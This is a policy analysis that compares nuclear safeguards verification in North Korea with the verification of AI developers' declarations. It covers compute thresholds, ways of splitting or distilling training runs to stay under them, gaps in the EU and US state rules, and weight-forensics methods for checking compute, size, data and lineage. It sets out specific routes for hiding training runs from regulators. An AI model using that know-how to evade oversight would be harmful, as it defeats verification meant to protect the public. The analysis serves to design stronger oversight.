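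A sample could look too young if it had lost americium. Steier warns that this makes the method unreliable for plutonium left in the environment, where plutonium and americium can separate chemically. The risk is smaller inside a glove box. Workers could also have purified the 1990 plutonium again in 1991, which would have made it date to 1991 without adding to the total. The ages alone can't exclude this, but a second purification leaves the share of plutonium-240 unchanged, so the mismatch between product and waste required another source of plutonium.

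The method is very precise under good conditions. Fitzgerald and Inn, in *How Old Is It?*, tested it on a 38-year-old reference sample from the US national standards institute and came within two weeks of the documented separation date. Swipes from a working plant are messier than a reference sample, but the dates at issue in North Korea were about a year apart, so even an error of several months would still have left them distinguishable. Sturm, Koepf and Bosko (2021), in *Development Of Pu/Am-241 Age Dating Capabilities For Analysis Of Nuclear Materials*, describe how the IAEA uses the method to check declared material and detect undeclared material.

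### Grams or kilograms

These measurements could not show how much plutonium was missing, because a gram and a kilogram from the same batch have the same isotopes and the same age. Inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the research reactor than it had declared, which would have yielded at most a few tens of grams. Or it might have removed more rods from the Yongbyon reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), officials told North Korea in January 1993 that they could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms".

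Waste could have narrowed the range, because every campaign leaves some. North Korea said that the damaged rods had contained about 0.13 kg of plutonium, and that it had recovered about 0.09 kg and lost the other 0.04 kg to waste and equipment. If the plant always lost the same share, 1 kg of plutonium in hidden waste tanks would have meant that it had processed more than 3 kg and recovered more than 2 kg.

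From autumn 1992, other governments gave the agency information about two possible waste sites at Yongbyon. American satellite photographs showed an outdoor waste store, which North Korea had later covered with earth and landscaped, and a two-storey building near the reprocessing plant. Trenches that might have held pipes ran between the building and the plant. In later photographs, earth banked against the building hid its lower storey. Inspectors had visited the building in September 1992 and seen only one floor. The agency already had grounds for suspicion from its samples, but it needed the photographs to know where to look.

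On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix formally requested access to both sites under the rules for special inspections. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. It also objected that the agency was using intelligence from a hostile state. In March it announced that it would withdraw from the NPT, calling the intelligence an American fabrication and predicting that opening one military site would lead to demands to open another. But the agency's doubts had started with its own samples. A state in North Korea's position does have reason to worry about inspections guided by its enemy, and Blix offered to discuss arrangements that would protect military secrets without weakening the inspection.

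On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The finding rested on North Korea's refusal of access, so the Board did not have to decide whether hidden plutonium existed. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, went further and described North Korea as hiding the extent of its past production. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June but allowed inspectors only limited work. It was still refusing the special inspection in September, when Blix made the report contained in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993).

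The fuel still in the reactor offered another way to find out what had happened. North Korea said that nearly all of it had been there since 1986. But the reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to replace at least half the core. Rods loaded in 1989 would have been irradiated less than rods that had been in the same positions since 1986. Inspectors therefore wanted to measure a few hundred rods from known positions.

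In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel rods from the reactor without the safeguards the IAEA had requested. It soon let inspectors watch, but not choose rods to measure. It offered to let them sample the rods later from a storage pond, but the inspectors declined because they would no longer know where in the reactor each rod had been. Almost all the fuel was out within a month. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) concludes that the agency has never been able to verify North Korea's 1992 declaration.

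Albright estimated that if North Korea did replace fuel in 1989, it could have removed 25 to 50 tonnes, containing 7 to 14 kg of plutonium, which might have been enough for one or two weapons. He cautioned that such estimates might be high, since no analyst wanted to underestimate what North Korea had. Whether it replaced the fuel remains unresolved. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) estimates the country's 2020 stockpile at 40.4 kg if it removed no fuel before 1994, and at 45.7 kg if it replaced the whole core in 1989. The uncertainty in each figure is 8 kg or more, so estimates of the present stockpile can't show which history is right.

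### Reading a reactor's past from its graphite

The permanent parts of a reactor can hold evidence of how much plutonium it made, even after the fuel is gone. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, proposed using this evidence to check whether states had declared all their weapons material, since operators can falsify their records, and gave North Korea as an example. In many reactors, these parts include large blocks of graphite, which slow the neutrons down. As the reactor runs, the neutrons that produce plutonium also slowly change the atoms in the graphite, so measuring those changes gives an estimate of the total plutonium output.

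Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed this idea into the graphite isotope ratio method. Reactor graphite contains traces of other elements, including boron. Natural boron has about four atoms of boron-11 for every atom of boron-10. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons far more readily than boron-11, so the ratio of boron-11 to boron-10 rises over the reactor's life. Inspectors know the starting ratio, so they do not need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained. They take samples at several points, since neutron exposure varies across the reactor, and use a computer model to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has produced.

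De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt simulated the Yongbyon reactor and fitted a formula that inspectors could use for a first estimate:

plutonium produced (kg) ≈ 32.0 × ln(B-11/B-10) − 45.0

The natural ratio of about 4.1 gives roughly zero plutonium, as it should for an unused reactor. A ratio of 44.9 gives about 77 kg, their estimate of the reactor's total production from 1986 to 2018. Suppose North Korea declared only 65 kg. That total implies a ratio of about 31. If inspectors measured 44.9, they would know the declaration was about 12 kg short, even if they had never seen the missing plutonium or any record of it.

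Fetter expected an accuracy of about 10%. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) reports a standard error of less than 2% for graphite reactors whose design and materials are well known. The laboratory tested the method at full scale on a British power reactor in the mid-1990s. For Yongbyon, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt calculate that a 1% error in measuring the boron ratio would shift the plutonium estimate by only 0.6 kg. This figure leaves out errors in the computer model and in what inspectors know about the reactor's operation, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

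Such accuracy may be enough for a small programme but not for a large one. An error of 2% on 77 kg is about 1.5 kg, less than a weapon needs. Wood and colleagues estimate that the method could measure Russia's total output of about 145 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium to within about 1%. That is much smaller than the 8-tonne uncertainty in the best existing estimate, but 1% of Russia's total is still enough for about 180 weapons. As of 2014, no one had formally used the method.

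Inspectors also need physical access to the reactor before anyone dismantles it, and the graphite has to be original. If North Korea had replaced the blocks, measurements would cover only the period since the replacement. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt suggest using samarium isotopes in that case because they are more sensitive to short exposures. The method gives a total without dates, so measurements now could not by themselves show whether North Korea changed the fuel in 1989. The method also cannot show how much of the plutonium a state later separated. Fetter noted a further problem, mainly for reactors that use heavy water instead of graphite. Operators can use the neutrons to make tritium, another weapons material, and the total exposure does not show whether they made tritium or plutonium.

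De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt write that knowing past production would let inspectors verify that a country's declarations are complete. This is true only for plutonium from reactors that inspectors know about. A perfect measurement at Yongbyon would provide no information about a second reactor hidden elsewhere.

### What made these inferences possible

Inspectors in North Korea could date plutonium samples by the decay of plutonium-241, which happens at a rate nobody can change and leaves a record whether or not anyone chooses to keep one. To falsify the age of a sample, North Korea would have had to purify the plutonium again or remove every trace from the glove boxes.

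Inspectors could also compare quantities that had to balance. Fuel with a given exposure contains a predictable amount and mix of plutonium, which reprocessing divides between the product and the waste. If North Korea made a false statement about one of these, it would escape detection only if it agreed with measurements of the others. A mismatch in the isotopes could show that something was missing, but not how much. To find that out, inspectors also needed to measure all the waste, which is why the two sites mattered.

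Graphite provides a third kind of evidence, because it is part of the reactor and changes as the reactor runs. A state can hide the fuel and falsify the logbook, but the change in the graphite's boron remains as long as the original graphite does. Fuel rods provide similar evidence for the time they spend in a reactor, but North Korea made theirs useless for this purpose by moving them without recording their positions.

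All of these methods require the undeclared activity to involve something that inspectors can examine. Swipes from glove boxes exposed North Korea's undeclared campaigns because it had apparently run them in the same plant as the declared one. North Korea may also have had a hidden plant that, like Iraq's at Tarmiya, left no trace in what inspectors examined. It told inspectors that it had gone straight from laboratory experiments to an industrial plant, without building a pilot plant, but Albright reports that some people suspected there was an undiscovered one. Swipes from the Radiochemical Laboratory could not settle that question, because plutonium separated in a pilot plant might never have passed through the laboratory's glove boxes.

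## What would an AI developer have to declare for completeness to mean anything?

The IAEA could suspect North Korea of leaving plutonium out of its declaration because North Korea had a duty to report all its nuclear material, and because inspectors can measure plutonium in grams. A declaration can be incomplete only if a rule specifies what it must include, so an AI agreement has to create both a duty to report and a unit for measuring what is reported.

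Choosing a unit to declare is hard because developers make a model in several steps. They typically test ideas in many small training runs, called experiments, before starting one very long run. During the long run they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so they can recover from a crash. They then train the final copy further, by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. They may sell several versions of the result. An agreement could require developers to list any of these runs, checkpoints or versions.

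### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | What the developer lists | What it may lawfully omit |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Every model it offers to outsiders | Any model it keeps for itself, however large |
| Trained models | Every finished model, released or not | Runs it abandoned, and anything else the rule doesn't count as a finished model |
| Training runs above a FLOP threshold | Every run over the threshold | Every run under it, even if several feed one model |
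| Checkpoints | Every saved copy of the weights | Work that saves no weights, such as running one model to write training data for another |
| Experiments | Every trial run, however small | Work other than trial runs, including the main run unless another rule covers it |
| Large uses of chips | What each large cluster did, whether training or not | Work on too few chips, or for too short a time, to count as large |

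A list of released models is the easiest to check, since outsiders can see what a company sells. But the list could be complete and still leave out the company's most capable model, if the company kept that model for its own researchers.

Listing all trained models closes that gap, but the rule then has to define what counts as a model. A company that fine-tunes one model for 200 customers has trained either 1 model or 201, depending on the definition. It could also stop a training run a day before the planned end and call it abandoned, although the weights would work almost as well as those from a finished run.

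A training run that saves a checkpoint every two hours for 100 days produces 1,200 checkpoints. If the model has a trillion weights and each takes two bytes, the full set fills 2,400 terabytes, and most of the checkpoints add little information beyond what the last one contains. Some still matter, because a company could present a checkpoint from halfway through a run as the finished model and keep the final weights to itself. A rule could require the last checkpoint of every run and a few earlier ones that the inspector picks.

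Each experiment may be too small to matter on its own, but a thousand runs of 10²² FLOP add up to 10²⁵ FLOP. If a full list of runs leaked, it would show competitors what the company is trying. Declaring only runs above a certain size avoids most of the paperwork, but it requires a definition of what counts as one run.

### Two runs under one threshold

Suppose a rule requires developers to declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer makes two runs of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and combines the results. With 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, each run takes about 17 days.

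If the rule counts each run separately, both runs are under the threshold and the developer has nothing to declare. Its empty declaration would be correct and complete even if the second run started from the first run's final weights, so that the two amounted to a single run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a pause in the middle.

If the rule instead adds up all the training behind a model's weights, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer has to declare the model. Three American states count roughly this way, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* count the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". A developer in these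 states could not avoid the threshold by splitting a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP into two consecutive halves.

The developer could also combine the runs by distillation, training a teacher in the first and its student in the second. The student's weights don't descend from the teacher's, so it is hard to call the student a modification of the teacher. On a plain reading, the three state laws treat the two runs as separate. The preamble of the EU's AI Act does count the computing used to generate synthetic data, which would include running the teacher to write the student's examples. It does not mention the computing used to train the teacher, which is usually far more.

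A rule could close this gap by also covering any run whose weights or outputs went into the final model. But the internet now contains so much text written by AI models that almost every new model learns something from older ones. The rule would need a limit, such as counting only teacher models that the developer trained itself and deliberately used to produce training data. Under such a rule, a developer who wanted to hide the connection between two declared runs would have to lie about it.

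Two companies could also divide the work. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which might cover such an arrangement. California's act includes affiliates' revenue in a company's total, but its definition of a frontier model doesn't mention affiliates.

### Lower thresholds in the treaty draft

A lower threshold makes splitting more laborious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty draft of November 2025, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require authorities to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers could carry out smaller runs freely.

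Each of the two runs in the example would be six times the limit. To avoid the authorities' notice, the developer would have to divide the work into at least 1,200 runs. If it used about a dozen larger runs instead, each would need approval, and the authorities could ask what the developer meant to do with the results. The lower threshold is meant to let them see the separate runs before anyone combines the results into a prohibited model.

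The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than about 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for training), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the chip speed assumed above, they would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. A developer could therefore stay within the chip limit and still complete a run that should have had approval, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow. If a developer could use 60 such groups of chips to train one model, the five years would shrink to a month, so the limit's effectiveness also depends on whether inspectors count related groups together.

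These thresholds are very low by current standards. The ban would begin at a hundredth of the compute at which the three state laws start to apply. The draft is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, and it acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. A treaty meant only to track the largest models would have less reason to burden small developers.

### Why declare chips

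Baker and colleagues propose declaring large clusters and their uses. This gives the inspector a total for the declared hardware and avoids the need to define a model, because a chip exists regardless of how its owner describes the work it does.

Suppose a company owns 20,000 chips, which provide 1.8 million chip-days over 90 days. The company attributes 900,000 chip-days to training, 700,000 to answering customers' queries and 150,000 to experiments and repairs. That leaves 50,000 unexplained, enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company could use them to hide a training run that the treaty draft would ban, though not one above the EU's threshold. A list of three models would not reveal this gap, because it gives no total to compare with the declared uses.

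One declaration could also serve many rules. Baker and colleagues point out that whatever the rule, the inspector first has to identify the models, data and code that a party used, and can then run the required tests on them. The record should therefore include the weights, whether or not the developer releases the model. Without them, the inspector would know that 900,000 chip-days went into training but could not examine the resulting model.

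This is a lot to ask of a company. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would have parties report through technology that keeps the details confidential, and would exempt smaller-scale work. But the smallest use that would count as large, roughly 2,000 chips running for two months, performs about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the treaty draft's limit. A party could omit a run that the treaty would ban and its declaration would still be complete under these rules, so an agreement with limits that low would need a more detailed declaration.

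### What current rules require for unreleased models

None of the main rules in Europe and the United States requires a full declaration of this kind. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and California's act since January 2026. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) respectively. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary.

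| Rule | Who declares, and to whom | What they declare about a model they never release | When | Who may look for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, to the European Commission | That the model meets the threshold, unless an exclusion applies | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will | The Commission, once it learns of a model |
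| California, SB 53 | Large developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The act creates no inspectors, but protects some employees who report violations |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The same kind of summary | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | The act creates no inspectors, but the office can require more reporting |
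| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers, to the state's emergency management agency | The same kind of summary | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts | An outside auditor every year from 2028, and employees as in California |
| White House accord | The six companies, to committees of their own boards | Findings on whether internal controls work | The controls apply during training and deployment | An outside auditor or evaluator, who checks the controls |

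The three state laws share most of their wording. Their main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and has annual revenue above $500 million. Suppose such a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, keeps it private and distils it into a product. The company must publish a report on a frontier model only when it deploys the model, that is, makes it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. It therefore does not have to publish one on the teacher.

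The company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, and send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of that risk. But one summary could cover all its internal models, and none of the three acts requires the company to name the teacher or state its size. If the company leaves the teacher unused on a disk, there may be nothing to summarise. The company could obey all three acts without the states knowing how many large models it holds.

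All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. These provisions mainly protect correctness. A prosecutor might argue that a summary was misleading because it omitted the company's most dangerous model, but would first have to find out about the model.

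An employee could provide that lead. California's new whistleblower protection covers employees who report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who operates the cluster might well know about a secret run but would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section of its own.

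Illinois goes further than any other state in requiring outside checks. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, though they may insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on their premises and take no notes. An auditor could discover that a company had deployed a frontier model without the required report, or had assessed the risk of an internal model and never sent the summary. But auditors are asked to check compliance with the act, which doesn't require developers to list their models. An auditor would therefore have no omission to report if a company had trained a secret model but met its duties under the act.

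New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. Each state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. Anyone could then check whether a well-known AI company is missing, but the list will not show which models each company has.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an entry for each model. The provider of a general-purpose model above the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold must notify the Commission. The deadline can fall before training ends, because it runs from when the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, contrasts this reporting to regulators with California's public reports.

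The Act as adopted in 2024 also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that intends to sell a model has to notify the Commission early, while one that never means to release it can argue that it has no duty to notify. The Act's preamble treats a company's own model as outside the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accordingly treat internal use that is essential to such a product or service as placing the model on the market.

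The teacher in the example is a hard case under this test. The company never offers it to anyone, but a regulator could reasonably call it essential because the company could not have made its product without it. The company could reply that customers use only the student. Its case for not declaring the teacher would be much stronger if it had kept the teacher purely for research.

The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk without being notified of it. It can also demand information from providers, evaluate models and, since August 2026, fine companies that don't comply. These powers are useful for following up a lead, but the EU AI Act doesn't require companies to account for their chips, so the Commission may never get a lead to follow up.

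The US federal government relies on developers' cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 encourages them to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Because the 30 days are counted from the release date, the period is undefined for a model the developer doesn't plan to release.

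The White House accord applies before release. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its wording. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) during both training and deployment. Each also agreed to have an internal team check that the controls work, to bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and to send the reports to an independent committee of its board.

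*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message as telling companies to police themselves. The accord appoints no government auditor and sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. An auditor who took the commitment to monitor training seriously might ask for a list of every run, since nobody can confirm that a company monitors all its training without knowing what it trains. But under the accord, auditors assess whether the controls work as intended, and a company could define those controls to cover only the models it has chosen to disclose to them.

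The two state laws with disclosure statements could later require more without new legislation. New York lets its new office decide what information the statement must contain and consider further reporting requirements, so the office could probably ask for a list of large training runs. Illinois also lets its agency decide what the statement must contain. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The review must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

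## How well can weights confirm what a developer says about the same model?

An inspector who has a model's weights can count its parameters exactly and can often tell whether it descends from another model whose weights are also available. Learning what data went into the model is much harder, and nobody has shown how to work out from finished weights how much computing the training took. This is a serious gap because the EU and the American states use that amount, measured in FLOP, to decide which models their rules cover.

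### Compute

Researchers usually estimate a language model's training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. Text that the developer uses twice counts twice toward D. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of small language models, explains the factor of 6. A network needs about 2 operations per parameter to process a token, one multiplication and one addition, and about 4 more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

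The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it gives:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If the developer trained the same network on 30 trillion tokens, the compute would double to 1.26 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The file would take up about 140 gigabytes either way, so the inspector can read N from it but has to get D from somewhere else.

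Models of equal size can differ 15-fold in training compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists several models with 3 billion parameters. One was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, and another on 15 trillion, which comes to about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

Some kinds of training need a different count. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so N has to be the number each token uses, which an inspector can work out from the architecture. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates the answers it will learn from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds one pass for generating them and another for a reference copy of the model to score them, for a total of about 10 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. Distillation can also add the teacher's computation.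 If a teacher with 400 billion parameters scored all 15 trillion of a student's tokens, the scoring would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice as much as training the 70-billion-parameter student.

Outsiders generally take D from the developer. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, compares that model with others using token counts from public reports and model cards, and warns that the results are estimates, not measured totals. For one model family, it had to assume that the developer used as many tokens as for the previous generation. An inspector who calculated C this way would be checking one of the developer's claims against another.

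A few methods look for traces of D in the weights themselves. The most direct uses quantisation, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits so that the model is cheaper to run. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that rounding does more damage to models that have trained on more tokens. A possible reason is that the weights change less and less as training goes on, so the model comes to depend on fine differences that rounding removes. The study rounded over 1,500 saved copies of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

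added loss ≈ 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

An inspector could round a declared model's weights to fewer bits, measure how much its loss (its error in predicting text) increases, and use that increase to calculate how many tokens the model was trained on. Doubling the number of training tokens should make the increase about 44% larger, which is enough in principle to distinguish 15 trillion tokens from 30 trillion.

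However, the models used to derive the formula were trained on at most 206 billion tokens, so using it at 15 trillion means extrapolating by a factor of more than 70. The calculation also magnifies errors, so if the inspector's figure for the added loss were 20% too high, the estimate of D would be about 40% too high.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that rounding damage rises abruptly when the learning rate falls, regardless of how much data the model has seen. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. The paper concludes that learning-rate settings explain most of the relationship the 2024 study found. An inspector would therefore have to know the learning-rate schedule, which the weights do not record either.

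Another approach examines individual tokens. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and training changes the rows of common tokens more than those of rare ones. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found that simple indicators of poorly trained tokens strongly correlate with how often each token appeared in the training data. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) uses the lengths of these rows to estimate how often particular tokens appeared in recent models' training data. One model, Qwen3.8, has 243 spare rows that no text can select, which show what a row looks like when no training text uses it. But the method gives only each token's share of the data, and the developer has not disclosed the total, so the study reports its results per trillion training tokens.

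In one very small case, the weights were enough to estimate how long training had lasted. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of an image classifier that had stopped training after three updates, and Claude inferred that there had been about three. It used a set of running averages that start from known values. Under the usual settings, each update replaces a tenth of the old average, so 73% of the starting value remains after three updates but less than 0.003% after a hundred. This method therefore works only when training stopped very early.

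Nobody has validated any of these methods on a frontier model. Today, an inspector with only the finished weights could not reliably tell a training run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from one twice as large.

### Inferring size from memorised text

An inspector may want to check that the model a company offers to customers is the one it declared. If the inspector can only send the model prompts and read its answers, they can't count its parameters. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates the number from how well a model has memorised famous texts. The method assumes that almost every developer trains on these texts and that larger models can memorise more of them.

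Nikolić took random fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from each of 37 texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asked models for the next word. Four recent, obscure texts showed how well each model could guess words it had not memorised. Testing one model took 123,000 prompts. Nikolić then reduced each model's scores to a single number and converted it into a parameter count, using a curve fitted to models of known size.

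Nikolić tested the method on 19 dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. He left out each model in turn and estimated its size using the other 18, and every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. He also built a test for whether one model is larger than another. Across all 342 ordered pairs of the 19 models, about 90% of the test's positive results were correct, and it identified about 90% of the pairs in which the first model was larger.

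An error of a factor of two in N causes an equal error in C, so the estimate could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold even if the inspector knew D. For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a lower bound on the total size. The bounds were correct for all 16 such models that Nikolić tested, but some were very loose, such as a bound of 111 billion parameters for a model with a trillion.

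A lower bound is still useful against a developer that understates a model's size. If the developer declares 70 billion parameters and the bound is 111 billion, the inspector has good reason to ask for an explanation. A bound of 35 billion would be consistent with the declaration, but also with a model ten times larger than declared. Nikolić does not claim that the method works against a developer that deliberately suppresses what its model has memorised, which would make the model look smaller.

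### Training data

A rule might ban certain training data or require developers to describe what they used. Two recent methods are meant to identify the data used to fine-tune a model when the inspector has both its weights and the base model's weights from before fine-tuning. Each training example shifts the weights in a particular direction, and the difference between the two sets of weights is the combined result of these shifts. Both methods search for data that would have shifted the base model's weights in the direction of that difference.

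Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate what proportion of the fine-tuning data came from each of several known sources, or domains. Their method has three steps:

1. It blends the base and final weights in different proportions to make 15 intermediate models, which stand in for the checkpoints that the developer did not release.
2. At each intermediate model, it calculates how strongly sample texts from each domain would push the weights towards the final model.
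3. It converts these scores into proportions, either with a fixed formula or with a small neural network. To train that network, the inspector fine-tunes the base model many times on known mixtures.

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2 Small, two old language models with a little over 100 million parameters each. They fine-tuned each model on 40 different mixtures of each of four text collections. The best version's estimates of each domain's share were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2 Small, whose design is closer to that of today's language models. Guessing equal shares gives an average error of 15.4 points, so WARP removed only about a third of that error for GPT-2 Small. WARP worked better with blended models than with real checkpoints, perhaps because real training takes a noisier path.

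With errors of this size, an inspector could catch a developer that declared 10% medical text and used 60%, but not one that used 20%. WARP's estimated shares also always add up to 100% across the domains on the inspector's list. If the developer trained on a domain not on the list, WARP will divide that domain's share among the others, and the output will not show the omission. Huang and colleagues leave large models and many-stage training to future work.

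Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, look for individual texts instead of proportions. Their method searches a large public collection for texts that, used together in training, would move the base model's weights towards those of the final model. They then train a fresh copy of the base model on the selected texts and test how well it performs.

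In one test, the final model was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to sort news stories by topic. Morris and colleagues gave their method only Wikipedia passages to choose from. A model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen passages sorted about 65% of the stories correctly, compared with 80% for one trained on the passages the method selected and 88% for one trained on the original fine-tuning data. The method produced similar improvements with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters.

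This shows that the weights contain useful information about the task, but the method does not recover the training data. It found encyclopedia passages that could replace news stories, but by the study's measures these passages were only slightly more similar to the true data than random passages. If the method selected a prohibited text, an inspector could not conclude that the developer had used it.

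A correct answer about training data can also come from a source other than the weights. Ahmed's study began as a check on a report by Takehi and colleagues that the AI model GPT-6 Astra could read another network's weights directly and describe what that network had learned to do. Ahmed trained image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters on five datasets, gave Claude every weight as text, and asked which dataset each network was trained on.

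Claude correctly named CIFAR-10, a very common collection of small pictures, with about 90% confidence. But it also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed scrambled the weights of a CIFAR-10 network until it performed slightly worse than chance, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. When he reordered the network's ten outputs, Claude correctly separated the vehicle outputs from the animal outputs, but it named them according to the standard order, so the labels were wrong.

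Ahmed concludes that Claude combined real calculations on the first and last layers with its prior knowledge of popular datasets. His tests were mostly single runs on tiny networks, without tools, and did not include GPT-6 Astra, so they don't refute the earlier report. But they do suggest that an inspector should also run any such method on scrambled weights, and should not give it the developer's declaration beforehand.

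### Lineage

A developer may declare that it trained a model from scratch or that it fine-tuned an older model. Weight forensics works best on this kind of claim, because the inspector can compare the declared model with the suspected ancestor instead of reconstructing the training run.

The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares only models' outputs. It sends the same random prompts to the declared model and its suspected ancestor and counts how often both produce the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes produce the same token too, so the test also compares the declared model with a set of unrelated control models. It reports a family relationship only if the declared model matches the suspected ancestor significantly more often than it matches any control.

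On two benchmarks with over 600 models of 30 million to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of the true relationships, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. The 90–95% figure would be lower if an inspector tested mostly unrelated models.

Similar output is also an imperfect sign of descent. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own derivative. The paper's test instead uses the order of the original model's training data. A language model remembers recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and its derivatives inherit this pattern. The test therefore checks whether the suspected derivative is better at predicting examples that came later in the original model's training.

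If the original developer shuffled its training data randomly, an unrelated model would match that order only by chance, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated exactly. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of an unrelated model matching the order so well was about 1 in 100 million or less. But the inspector needs the original model's training data in its original order, and few developers publish it.

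Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, need no training data and never run the models. Most language models consist of residual blocks, each of which calculates a correction and adds it to its input. One part of a block multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and later multiplies the result by a second matrix. Thakur and Khoury multiply the two matrices together to get a square matrix M, and split it into two parts:

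M = (tr(M)/d) × I + E

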